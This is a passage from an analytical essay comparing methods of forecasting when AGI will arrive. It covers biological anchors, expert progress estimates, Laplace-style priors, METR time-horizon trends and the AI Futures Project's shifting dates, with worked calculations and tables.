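But the middle anchors have their own problem, which Alexander passed on from a commenter, David Schneider-Joseph, in *Open Thread 422* (2026). Cotra assumed that the algorithms of 2020 were about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, give or take one. She based this on comparisons of technology with nature, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given about the same answer in 2000 or 2040, yet Cotra treated the figure as a measurement of 2020 and added algorithmic progress from that year on. Starting the count twenty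 years earlier would change the requirement by a little over two orders of magnitude at Cotra's slow rate of progress, and by more than nine at the rate Alexander reports. Alexander asked whether everyone had simply missed this problem, which is a concrete example of what Yudkowsky was complaining about.

Other defenders answered that Cotra was setting an upper bound on the date rather than trying to pinpoint it. They argued that training one enormous model with the methods of 2020 is a brute-force route to transformative AI, so if that becomes affordable by the 2050s, better ideas can only bring the date forward. A character in Yudkowsky's dialogue replies that ignorance might just as well push the date back, because nobody knows how much compute people will waste while they don't know how to build transformative AI. The defence is also hard to reconcile with Cotra's choice of 2050 as the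 median, because a date that better ideas can only bring forward is a poor median.

Brain-based forecasts have a mixed record. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces the method to Hans Moravec, who in 1988 compared the speed of computers with that of a running brain and predicted AGI for 2010. In 1999 he changed the date to 2040. But Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, using much the same method around 2000, each predicted the late 2020s, which now looks much better than most later forecasts. This is weak support for the method, because one of a handful of forecasts spread over thirty years was likely to land near the right date.

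Yudkowsky had also warned that a new way of building AI could invalidate any extrapolation from the old one. The 2026 essay argues that this happened with test-time compute, the computing power a model uses while it works on an answer. GPT-5 took at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the last, yet AI kept improving. A commenter replies that this gain is limited, because letting a model think for longer soon costs more than hiring a person. Alexander's broader defence is that people can still measure new methods by how much compute they save. That is an important success for the framework, since a truly different approach might have made compute a useless measure.

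Yudkowsky was right that the anchors are a weak basis for R, but this matters less the faster effective compute grows. Cotra's anchors span thirteen orders of magnitude. Compute would take about 33 years to grow that much at the rate Cotra assumed, but only about 13 at the rate Alexander reports. Someone who has no idea where R lies in that range still gets a date before 2040, provided that growth continues and that compute is what AI lacks. Kokotajlo, one of the early forecasters, took roughly this approach, keeping the compute framework but replacing the brain comparisons with direct estimates of what AGI would need.

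### Progress over twenty years

Other difficulty estimates don't rely on comparisons with the brain. The economist Robin Hanson, an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, made one after returning to a conference in the field. In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), he estimated that probability-related areas had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years, without noticeable acceleration. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away.

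Over the next five years, Hanson asked more experts the same question, each about their own subfield as it was conceived twenty years earlier. Without that condition, people would pick the areas where AI had done well. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for reasoning by analogy, Claire Cardie said 20% for natural language processing, and Aaron Dollar said less than 1% for robotic grasping. Boi Faltings said that in constraint satisfaction, where a program looks for a solution that obeys a set of rules, machines had passed humans twenty years before.

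This method is attractive because it relies on what people have seen for themselves. A researcher with twenty years in a field can estimate its progress over that time without a theory of the brain or of computing costs. The method then assumes that the field will keep progressing at its average past rate.

The centuries-long estimates come almost entirely from that assumption. Suppose a field covered 5% of the distance in twenty years, with its pace doubling every five years. At its average pace so far, it would need another 380 years to finish. If the doubling continues, it would need about 21. Someone looking back over the two decades would find it hard to tell which future to expect, because in both cases the field has done very little so far.

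In *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, AI Impacts tested the method with answers from its 2016 survey. Hanson's sample of about 15 experts implied a median wait of 372 years from 2020, while the 107 usable survey answers implied 36 years. Experience explains part of this tenfold difference. Answers from respondents with less than ten years in their subfield implied 24 years, those from respondents with at least ten implied 86, and those from respondents with at least twenty, only eight people, implied 142. If most of the progress came recently, a veteran's average includes many slow years that are a poor guide to the current speed, and 67% of the respondents did say that progress was accelerating. But newcomers may instead overrate what they have just seen, which would make the veterans' answers more reliable.

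One late answer in Hanson's collection shows how badly linear extrapolation can fail. In September 2017, Thore Husfeldt said that work on explanations humans can understand had come less than 0.5% of the way in twenty years. At that rate, the rest would take roughly four thousand years. Within about five years, people were asking ChatGPT to explain things to them. Husfeldt may have meant something narrower, such as programs that explain their own decisions, which is still an open problem. Even so, the four-thousand-year figure was a poor basis for planning.

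Hanson has since conceded, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that we also lack a good sense of how much research remains. He argues that this uncertainty still makes it unlikely that the research will be finished in only five years. If progress comes in small steps and we could be at any point in the process, we are probably not near the end. This argument is reasonable for someone with no other information, but it weakens as machines start to surpass people at one task after another, because that is evidence of how far along we are.

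### Missing abilities and missing revenue

Andrej Karpathy, who has worked on AI at OpenAI and Tesla, estimates how much work remains by listing what AI can't do. He told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025) that this would be the decade of agents, not the year of agents, as others in the industry had said. His standard was an agent that one would use like an employee or an intern. He said the agents of the time weren't intelligent enough for that, were poor at operating a computer and at handling images and sound, and lacked continual learning, the ability to retain what someone had told them.

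Lists like this are useful because they come from people who use the systems every day, and they name obstacles that an extrapolated curve would miss. Karpathy also had a historical reason for caution. Around 2013 much of the field turned to agents that played games, and Karpathy's project at OpenAI tried to teach agents to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. Both efforts came too early, because the agents first needed the general knowledge that language models later supplied. If abilities have to be developed in a certain order, the items on the list can't all be worked on at once, and the whole list takes longer than any single item.

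However, the list doesn't include how long the items will take. Patel asked why the answer was a decade and not one year or fifty. Karpathy cited about 15 years of watching predictions succeed and fail. He said the problems seemed solvable but difficult, and "it just feels like a decade to me."

Part of the list changed quickly. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026) reports that Karpathy wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November 2025, and that agents wrote 80% of it in December, after what he called a "threshold of coherence". By October 2026 he was describing agents that finish in weeks what had taken top professionals years, according to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* (2026). The decade estimate could still be right, since good coding agents may still lack continual learning, and in early 2026 Karpathy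 still compared their mistakes to those of a hasty junior developer. But although he could describe precisely what agents lacked, he did not foresee how much they would improve within two or three months.

Ege Erdil's argument for late dates, in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), is the most quantitative of these. Erdil uses revenue to measure how much work remains. People whose jobs can be done from home earn about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States and perhaps $20 trillion worldwide, and AI that automated all remote work should bring in revenue on that scale. Erdil took the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue as the best record of how fast the industry was growing, and found that revenue would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years if the growth rate stayed constant.

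Erdil expected growth to slow. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, but after 2000 it doubled at most twice more in real terms. In the two years before the article, Nvidia's revenue had risen by a roughly constant amount each quarter, and at that pace the necessary growth would take centuries. Erdil assumed a path between steady doubling and this linear growth, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling. If the industry needs seven doublings and the first takes a year, steady doubling gets there in seven years, while Erdil's path takes about 26. Erdil's median estimate for full automation of remote work was about 20 years, with a 30% chance of it within ten.

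A second calculation gave Erdil a similar date. AI has tended to lose its cost advantage as it moves to harder work. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the research tasks that agents did in 2025. Erdil therefore assumed that AI would need at least as much computing power to do all remote work as the brains of the people who now do it. If each brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, humanity's total is nearly 10^25. Nvidia's data-centre chips had about 4 × 10^21 at the end of 2024, about one two-thousandth of that. Erdil projected that spending $10 trillion a year would buy 10^26 within 20 years.

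This is another biological anchor, for running AI instead of training it, and Yudkowsky's objection applies to it as well. Erdil has better evidence for the comparison than Cotra did. In early 2025 the AI industry earned about $10,000 a year for each top-end chip, close to the world's average income per person, and that figure had not risen since ChatGPT appeared, even though the models had become far more capable. But the date again depends heavily on how fast computing power grows. Erdil's projection implies that the world's AI computing power grows about 1.7 times a year. If it grew 3.6 times a year, as computing power for the largest training runs has, it would match all human brains in about six years. Total computing power may not grow that fast, but the gap between the two rates is wide enough that the date could be much earlier than Erdil projects.

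Erdil's dates have moved in that direction. In *AI Timelines* (2023), Erdil gave a median of 40 years, or about 2063, until AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs, while Cotra gave 13 years and Kokotajlo 4. The 2025 article moved Erdil's date to about 2045, and by November 2026 Erdil expected full automation by 2040. The wording of the milestone changed a little each time, but the expected date moved more than twenty years earlier in three years.

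## Does unpredictability support early dates?

If estimates as careful as Cotra's and Erdil's are this unstable, perhaps nobody should be confident that AGI is decades away. Some people go further and treat the instability as a reason to expect AGI soon.

The best-known version of the argument is Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), a response to people who wanted to postpone AI safety work until AGI was visibly close. Yudkowsky argues that key technologies often "still seem decades away, five years before they show up", even to the scientists who later build them.

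The title refers to a 1968 experiment in which Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. When alone, 75% of students responded, but only 10% did when two actors beside them pretended not to care. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it lets people leave without looking foolish. Yudkowsky expects the signs of AGI to resemble the smoke, with experts still arguing about them at the end.

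Yudkowsky gives several reasons why experts would miss an approaching breakthrough. Not seeing how to do something feels the same whether the solution is two years away or fifty. The date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, so a researcher with average knowledge has only weak evidence about it. Tools also improve quickly. When Yudkowsky asked how old a neural network result had to be before one graduate student could reproduce it in a week, the most common answer was five years. People who estimate the remaining work using today's tools will therefore overestimate it.

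At a conference, Yudkowsky once challenged a panel of prominent AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two gave tentative answers. One named a robot that puts away clean dishes without breaking them. The other said that no program would score 80 to 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can tell what a pronoun refers to. A recent result had been 50 to 60%, and a paper that appeared within about six weeks of the conference reported up to 70%.

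Yudkowsky goes too far in concluding that people who can't say what is impossible in two years shouldn't say what is impossible in ten. Anyone would hesitate to name the *least* impressive impossible feat, because it lies at the limit of what they can predict. A doctor can be sure that nobody will reach the age of 200 this decade without knowing how old the oldest person will be. But the panel's hesitation suggests that its members had not worked out their confident view of AGI in any detail.

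### Flight and fission in the record

The argument relies heavily on historical examples, and some of them are weaker than they look. Yudkowsky writes that in 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur told Orville that powered flight was fifty years away. According to *Great Aviation Quotes*, the story comes from a speech that Wilbur gave in Paris in November 1908. He was accepting a gold medal for flying, and the story was self-deprecating. He may well have made the remark, but he made it to his brother and was recalling it seven years later, so it is hardly a considered forecast.

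The physicist Ernest Rutherford is a worse example. In Yudkowsky's account, Rutherford called net energy from atomic fission "moonshine" in 1933, but nobody discovered fission until December 1938. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) points out that Rutherford was talking about firing protons at atoms with a new accelerator. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes a version of his remarks in which he referred only to "the means at present at our disposal" and "our present knowledge". *Nature* left out this qualification when it reported the talk.

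About one proton in a hundred million split a nucleus, and each split released about 17 million electron volts. If each proton carried one million electron volts, the beam used about six million times as much energy as it released. Rutherford was right about that method, and in 1936 he said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities. The historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford played down atomic energy on purpose because he feared the weapon it could lead to, in which case the "moonshine" remark was not an honest forecast.

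Yudkowsky's third case is Enrico Fermi, who built the first nuclear reactor. Early in 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard was warning colleagues that uranium might sustain a chain reaction, in which each splitting nucleus releases neutrons that split others. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, recounts that Fermi first responded "Nuts!" and, when pressed, put the chance of a chain reaction at 10%. The website, which accompanies a 2025 book that Yudkowsky co-wrote, presents the story as a warning about trusting an expert's first intuition.

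But Fermi was estimating whether a chain reaction was possible, not when someone would achieve it. The answer depended on how many neutrons each fission released, which nobody had measured. Fermi later explained that a slightly higher or lower number could have decided the matter. That spring, experiments in Paris and New York found an average of 2 or 3.5, enough to make a chain reaction plausible.

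*If Anyone Builds It* replies to such defences that people can always find plausible arguments against something that turns out to be true. That is correct, but the same reply would count against every low probability given to an event that later happened, even when the forecaster was well calibrated. Yudkowsky also says that Fermi made a fifty-year forecast in 1940, but admits he has lost the source.

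Badash and colleagues record better examples for Yudkowsky's case. In January 1936 Niels Bohr said of useful atomic energy that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, "the remoter this goal seems to become". The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium less than three years later. Szilard had thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933 and applied for a patent on it. He wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent in the last days of 1938, just as Hahn and Strassmann were finding what would make the reaction work. When the news reached Berkeley, Robert Oppenheimer "proved" that fission was impossible. A few hours later he saw the measurements, and he was soon talking about bombs.

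These stories still come from a biased sample, because people repeat failed predictions more often than successful ones. Wright's remark appears in Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation*, a list that leaves out correct predictions by design. A fair sample would include experts who said "decades" and were right, as well as the many people who said "soon" and were wrong. In 1900 the chemist Henry Bolton asked whether radium would light bicycles, and in January 1933 a headline read "Science Now Ready to Harness Vast Force", almost ten years before the first reactor. The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky made a better prediction in 1922, when he wrote that people would certainly control atomic energy, perhaps in the near future and perhaps only after a century.

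Yudkowsky accepts that experts who say "decades" are sometimes right, but argues that they would say it whether or not a breakthrough was near, which makes it weak evidence. Suppose a breakthrough has a 10% chance of arriving within five years. Experts call it decades away 95% of the time when it is more than five years off, and 80% of the time when it isn't. Hearing them say so lowers the chance from 10% to about 8.6%. If they said it equally often in both cases, the chance would stay at 10%. Discrediting the experts therefore returns a forecaster to the original 10%, but can't raise the figure above it.

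### A wider forecast is not an earlier one

A forecaster can expect a long wait just before an event happens without having made a mistake. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, a reader imagines rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is 20 rolls at the start and still 20 rolls just before the 1 appears. The hazard rate, the chance that the event happens on the next roll given that it has not happened yet, stays at 5% throughout.

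If AGI worked like this, with one roll a year, then each year until it arrived, an ideal forecaster would give an average wait of twenty years and a 14% chance of arrival within three. Someone who says "twenty years" may therefore be right and still have no grounds for ruling out arrival within the next few years.

An early date can be possible without being likely, and Yudkowsky does not claim otherwise. In his essay, he explicitly avoids saying that AGI is imminent, and suggests that the best past forecasters probably said "Could be tomorrow, could be decades".

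A lognormal distribution, a common choice for waiting times, shows the difference. In this distribution, the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. If the median wait is M years and the spread is σ, the chance that the event happens within t years is

P = Φ(ln(t/M) / σ)

where Φ is the standard cumulative bell curve. With a median of 20 years and a spread of 0.5, about two-thirds of the probability falls between 12 and 33 years. With a spread of 1.5, it falls between about 4 and 90 years.

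| Median wait | Spread (σ) | Chance within 3 years | Chance beyond 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.5 | under 0.01% | 1.4% |
| 20 years | 1 | 2.9% | 14% |
| 20 years | 1.5 | 10% | 23% |
| 2 years | 0.5 | 79% | almost 0% |
| 2 years | 1.5 | 61% | 1.2% |

Admitting more uncertainty can greatly change a late forecast. Widening the spread from 0.5 to 1.5 raises the chance of AGI within three years from less than 0.01%, which a government could ignore, to 10%. But it also raises the chance of waiting more than 60 years to 23%. The curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so a wait of more than 133 years is as likely as a wait of less than 3.

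As long as the median is 20 years, the chance within three years stays below 50%, however wide the spread. To make an early date likely, a forecaster has to shorten the median, which takes evidence about AI and not just about how badly people predict it. For someone who starts with a median of two years, the same uncertainty lowers the chance within three years from 79% to 61%.

Forecasters who agree on the median can also disagree about next year because they have different ideas of what is missing. A constant hazard rate suits a problem that needs one insight, which might come on any day. With a median of 20 years, it gives a 3.4% chance in the first year and about 10% within three. If the problem has several steps, which are unlikely to all finish in the first year, a lognormal curve is more suitable. With the same median and a log standard deviation of 1, it gives only 0.14% and 2.9%.

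### What ignorance alone gives

If expert opinion is worth little, a forecaster needs another source for a starting probability. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked what probability someone should give to the sun rising tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applies the same reasoning to AGI, defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

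Suppose AGI has the same unknown chance p of arriving each year, and that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. The chance of n years without AGI is the average of (1 − p)^n over all those values:

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 1)

In the same way, the chance of n + m years without AGI is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second result by the first gives the chance that the next m years also pass without AGI, given that n already have. That is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), and subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that AGI arrives in those m years:

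P = m/(n + m + 1)

Laplace's rule puts the chance of a first success in the next year at 1/(n + 2) after n years of failure. AI research began as a field at a conference at Dartmouth in 1956, so by 2026 it had gone 70 years without producing AGI. The rule then gives AGI a chance of about 1.4% in the next year, 3/74 (about 4%) in the next three years, and 10/81 (about 12%) in the next ten. The cumulative chance doesn't reach 50% until 2097. The yearly chance, or hazard rate, falls a little with each year of failure because a long wait suggests a hard problem.

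Assuming ignorance therefore gives early dates some weight, but the resulting median is nearly fifty years later than that of LEAP's experts. Even the rule's 12% may be too high. In 1956, the rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years, although ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast. These early figures also depend on an arbitrary choice of how long an attempt lasts. If each attempt lasts a month instead of a year, the chance within the first ten years rises to 99%.

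Davidson keeps the structure of Laplace's rule but makes its assumptions adjustable. The first-trial probability is the chance that the first attempt succeeds, which Laplace's rule fixes at 50%. The number of "virtual successes" sets how quickly failures lower the estimate. In an example from Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), the chance for the next attempt starts at 1 in 100. After 100 failures, it falls to 1 in 200 with one virtual success, but only to 1 in 110 with ten. With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/N, the formula becomes

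P = m/(n + m + N − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. Davidson chose N by looking at other ambitious technologies and research goals. For example, eleven major scientific and technological achievements took a median of 75 years. Davidson considered these comparisons fairly weak and settled on a range for 1/N from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300. At the end of 2020, the central value gave AGI a 4% chance by 2036, compared with 20% from Laplace's rule. For the ten years from 2026, it gives a chance of less than 3%.

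Besides using years, Davidson also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers, or in the compute used for the largest training run. A tenfold increase in compute contains about 231 trials, however long it takes. Research and compute have been growing fast, so the research and compute definitions fit far more trials into the coming years and raise the estimated chance of AGI. The table shows Davidson's estimates, as of the end of 2020, of the chance of AGI by 2036.

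| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial probability | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The last column starts in 2000, roughly when researchers could first afford as much computing power as Davidson thinks the brain uses. Someone who considers that much computing power essential for AGI will learn little from earlier failures to build it. After weighing the different versions, Davidson gave AGI an 8% chance by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100.

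Starting with a lower estimate of the chance of AGI in 1956 can lead to a higher estimate today. In the comments on his *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson considers someone who begins with a 20% belief that AGI is impossible and otherwise follows Laplace's rule. The rule makes early success so likely that, after decades of failure, this person's belief that AGI is impossible rises above 90% and their probability of AGI by 2036 falls below 2%. If they instead start with a first-trial probability of 1/100, the failures are less surprising, and their probability of AGI by 2036 is 6.3%.

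A commenter on a LessWrong copy of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* calls the model useless because AI research has no clear "first trial". Research isn't a series of separate attempts, but this matters less than the commenter suggests. Davidson also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. After a few decades, these models' yearly chances of success were within a factor of two of the simpler model's.

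It matters more that the model, by design, leaves out how close AI already is to AGI. In 2021, Davidson thought this made the near-term figures too high, since the best systems were far from AGI. Now that AI can complete tasks that take experts hours, the omission probably makes those figures too low.

### The same doubt applies to early forecasts

Sceptics of early dates can reply that if nobody can foresee when AGI will arrive, nobody can foresee that it will arrive in 2027. Yudkowsky writes that confident predictions of timing are rarely possible more than one or two years ahead, which counts as much against a firm forecast of AGI within five years as against a firm forecast of no AGI for thirty. Toby Ord likewise warns in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that uncertainty does not justify picking whichever date one prefers.

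Some evidence suggests that both camps are overconfident. In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) describes asking readers 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, each to be answered with a range they were 90% sure would contain the truth. One question was what share of human contestants the best AI would beat in a programming contest. The ranges overlapped so little that no result could fall inside more than half of them, even though readers could have answered "0 to 100%" and been certain to be right. Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question, both among people who expected AGI soon and among those who thought AI was a fad.

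The best answer from forecasters who predict early dates is that they rely on measured trends, such as the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, rather than on ignorance. Measurements can settle some questions that people could otherwise only guess at. Before the spring of 1939, physicists did not know whether uranium released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. Once they had counted the neutrons, Fermi's 10% estimate was out of date. But they could not tell from the count when a reactor would work. The first reactor worked in December 1942, after Fermi's team had found purer materials and built dozens of experimental piles.

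Laplace's rule puts the odds of AGI within three years at 3 to 71. For evidence from trends to make that an even bet, the trends would have to be about 24 times as likely if AGI is that close as if it isn't. For AGI within ten years, they would have to be about 7 times as likely. With Davidson's central assumption and yearly trials, those ratios rise to 123 and 37. Stories of surprised experts are weak evidence by this standard, since experts also say "decades" when a breakthrough really is decades away.

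## The case for early dates from trends and insiders

Several measures of AI's ability and use have grown at a fairly steady rate for years, and many people who build AI systems expect the growth to continue or speed up.

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which rates a model by how long the software tasks it can complete would take a programmer. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could complete tasks of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 managed 4-minute tasks in March 2023, o1 managed 40-minute tasks in December 2024, and GPT-5 managed 3-hour tasks in August 2025. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 12 hours. Between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 the horizon grew 180-fold, doubling every four to five months.

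METR published its latest figures on 20 November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

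Other measures have grown too. Even Naam, a critic of early forecasts, acknowledges in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a general score of AI ability, has risen steadily for years. Within OpenAI, agents' estimated success rate on two- to four-hour research tasks rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). In late 2025 the leading AI companies had revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* extrapolates this growth to $100 trillion, close to current world output, around the end of 2031. It gives this method only some weight, because revenue trends often change and nobody knows how much revenue would indicate AGI.

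Forecasters can extrapolate such trends without knowing how intelligence works or which abilities AI still lacks. The horizon kept growing when companies began training models to reason at length before answering, so its growth does not seem to depend on a single technique. The growth also doesn't have to continue for long. The horizon has doubled about twelve times since GPT-3.5, and going from a work week to a work year takes fewer than six more doublings.

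### From a time horizon to a date

METR tests models on more than a hundred software tasks. For most of them, it measures the task's length by paying skilled professionals to attempt it and averaging the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length at which this curve crosses 50%.

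To turn a horizon into a date, let h be the current horizon, H the horizon that the milestone requires, and d the doubling time. The wait is

T = d × log2(H/h)

If the current 50% horizon is 40 hours and the milestone requires a work year, or 2,000 hours, the horizon has to grow 50-fold, which takes 5.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, it would reach the milestone about 20 months after November 2026, in July 2028.

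The table shows the same calculation for other requirements and for two longer doubling times. METR (2026) measured a doubling time of about 196 days over the whole record and about 131 days since 2023.

| Required 50% horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 131 days | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work month | July 2027 | August 2027 | December 2027 |
| One work year | July 2028 | November 2028 | December 2029 |
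| Three work years | January 2029 | June 2029 | October 2030 |
| Ten work years | July 2029 | February 2030 | September 2031 |

Raising the requirement from one work year to ten delays the date by a year at the fastest rate and by less than two years at the slowest. The doubling time matters more when the requirement is long. For a requirement of one work month, the fastest and slowest rates give dates within six months of each other, but for ten work years the dates are more than two years apart.

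Errors in measuring the current horizon matter less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to include uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would shift a forecast date by about four months at the current rate.

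The psychologist Gary Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low standard and does not address reliability. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he points out that horizons are much shorter at 80%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. If the 80% horizon is a tenth of the 50% horizon, reaching the same length at 80% takes another 3.3 doublings, or about a year. The objection is therefore correct, but requiring 80% success delays the date only modestly as long as both horizons keep growing at similar rates, as they have so far. METR has not measured a 99% horizon, because that would take many more tasks.

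The required horizon is the weakest part of the calculation, because nobody has measured it. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can check the answers. The human times are also closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who knows the project. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks involve no other agents and rarely punish mistakes. Naam estimates that the benchmark trend implies horizons 33 to 41 times longer than those in daily work at OpenAI and Google.

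In November METR added tasks that require judgement, including designing an evaluation that METR could use. METR's staff found none of the results good enough, although Opus 5.5 came close. A year earlier, every model had fallen clearly short. If replacing human researchers depends on such judgement, a model could have a very long time horizon on checkable tasks and still be unable to replace them.

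### Which way the curve bends

A trend that has been exponential for a few years can later speed up or slow down. METR compared several curves on models released between 2019 and March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity in finite time. METR does not fit an S-shaped curve, because growth has shown no sign of slowing and the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential. These are good reasons not to guess when growth will level off, but they don't show that growth will continue.

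The effect of a bend in the trend depends on when it begins and how sharp it is. In the next table, the horizon starts at 40 hours and first doubles in 3.6 months, and each later doubling takes less or more time than the one before. In the last row, the growth rate falls by 30% with each doubling, as Erdil assumed for AI revenue, so each doubling takes about 43% longer than the last.

| Change in doubling time | One work year | Ten work years |
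|---|---|---|
| Each 10% shorter | March 2028 | September 2028 |
| No change | July 2028 | July 2029 |
| Each 10% longer | January 2029 | December 2030 |
| Each 43% longer | June 2031 | 2043 |

A mild slowdown hardly changes the projected date. To get a date in the 2040s from these numbers, a forecaster has to assume both a long required horizon and a sharp slowdown that starts almost immediately. Another way to reach a late date is to argue that the time horizon leaves out something essential, which is probably the better argument.

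So far the trend has mostly accelerated. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The latest figure is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written in early 2026, a METR employee notes that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. By November the horizon was about twice that.

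Some forecasters have underestimated a related trend by more. Using data up to April 2026, they predicted that the time horizon for tasks a model must answer immediately, without writing out its reasoning, would reach 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Their paper *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* now estimates that Astra's is probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

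Growth could also slow. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* attributed the recent speed to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error on tasks, and predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been using a small but fast-growing share of their computing power for this training, and that share can't keep growing so quickly once it is large. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet, but one in 2027 remains plausible. Expected accelerations also don't always happen. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that the 50% horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025, but METR measured GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes.

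The most recent doublings are the hardest to measure. Lee reports that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test. That is a range of 3.7 doublings, or more than a year of growth at the current rate. METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. The new set has longer tasks, but most of their human completion times are estimates. The 2026 speed-up is therefore less certain than the long-run growth, which is well established.

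### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project has done more than any other group to turn such trends into dated forecasts. In its *AI 2027* scenario, AI agents automate programming and then AI research during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it one period at a time, drawing on extrapolated trends, war games and expert feedback. They described it as one of many possible futures, and it was their most likely path rather than their median forecast, but readers can still fairly compare its pace with real events.

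At the end of December 2025 the group published the AI Futures Model, which simulates how AI progress speeds up as AI takes over coding and research. Its main early milestone is the Automated Coder (AC), reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. According to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*, Kokotajlo said events were going somewhat slower than in the scenario and his own forecast was now around 2030. News reports described this as a retreat. The risk expert Malcolm Murray said many others had also moved their dates later as they saw how uneven AI's performance was, according to the Romanian report *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* from Antena 3.

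The group's dates then moved earlier three times in a row. In the first two updates, it gave these medians for AC:

| Update | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 model | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the April change mainly to faster growth in the time horizon. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Opus 4.6 also impressed him so much that he lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon needed for AC from three years to one.

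By August the group wanted an alternative to the time horizon. Nobody knew what horizon AC required, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagreed about how quickly growth in the horizon would accelerate, which could change the date a great deal. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore added revenue and coding uplift as inputs. Coding uplift is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it.

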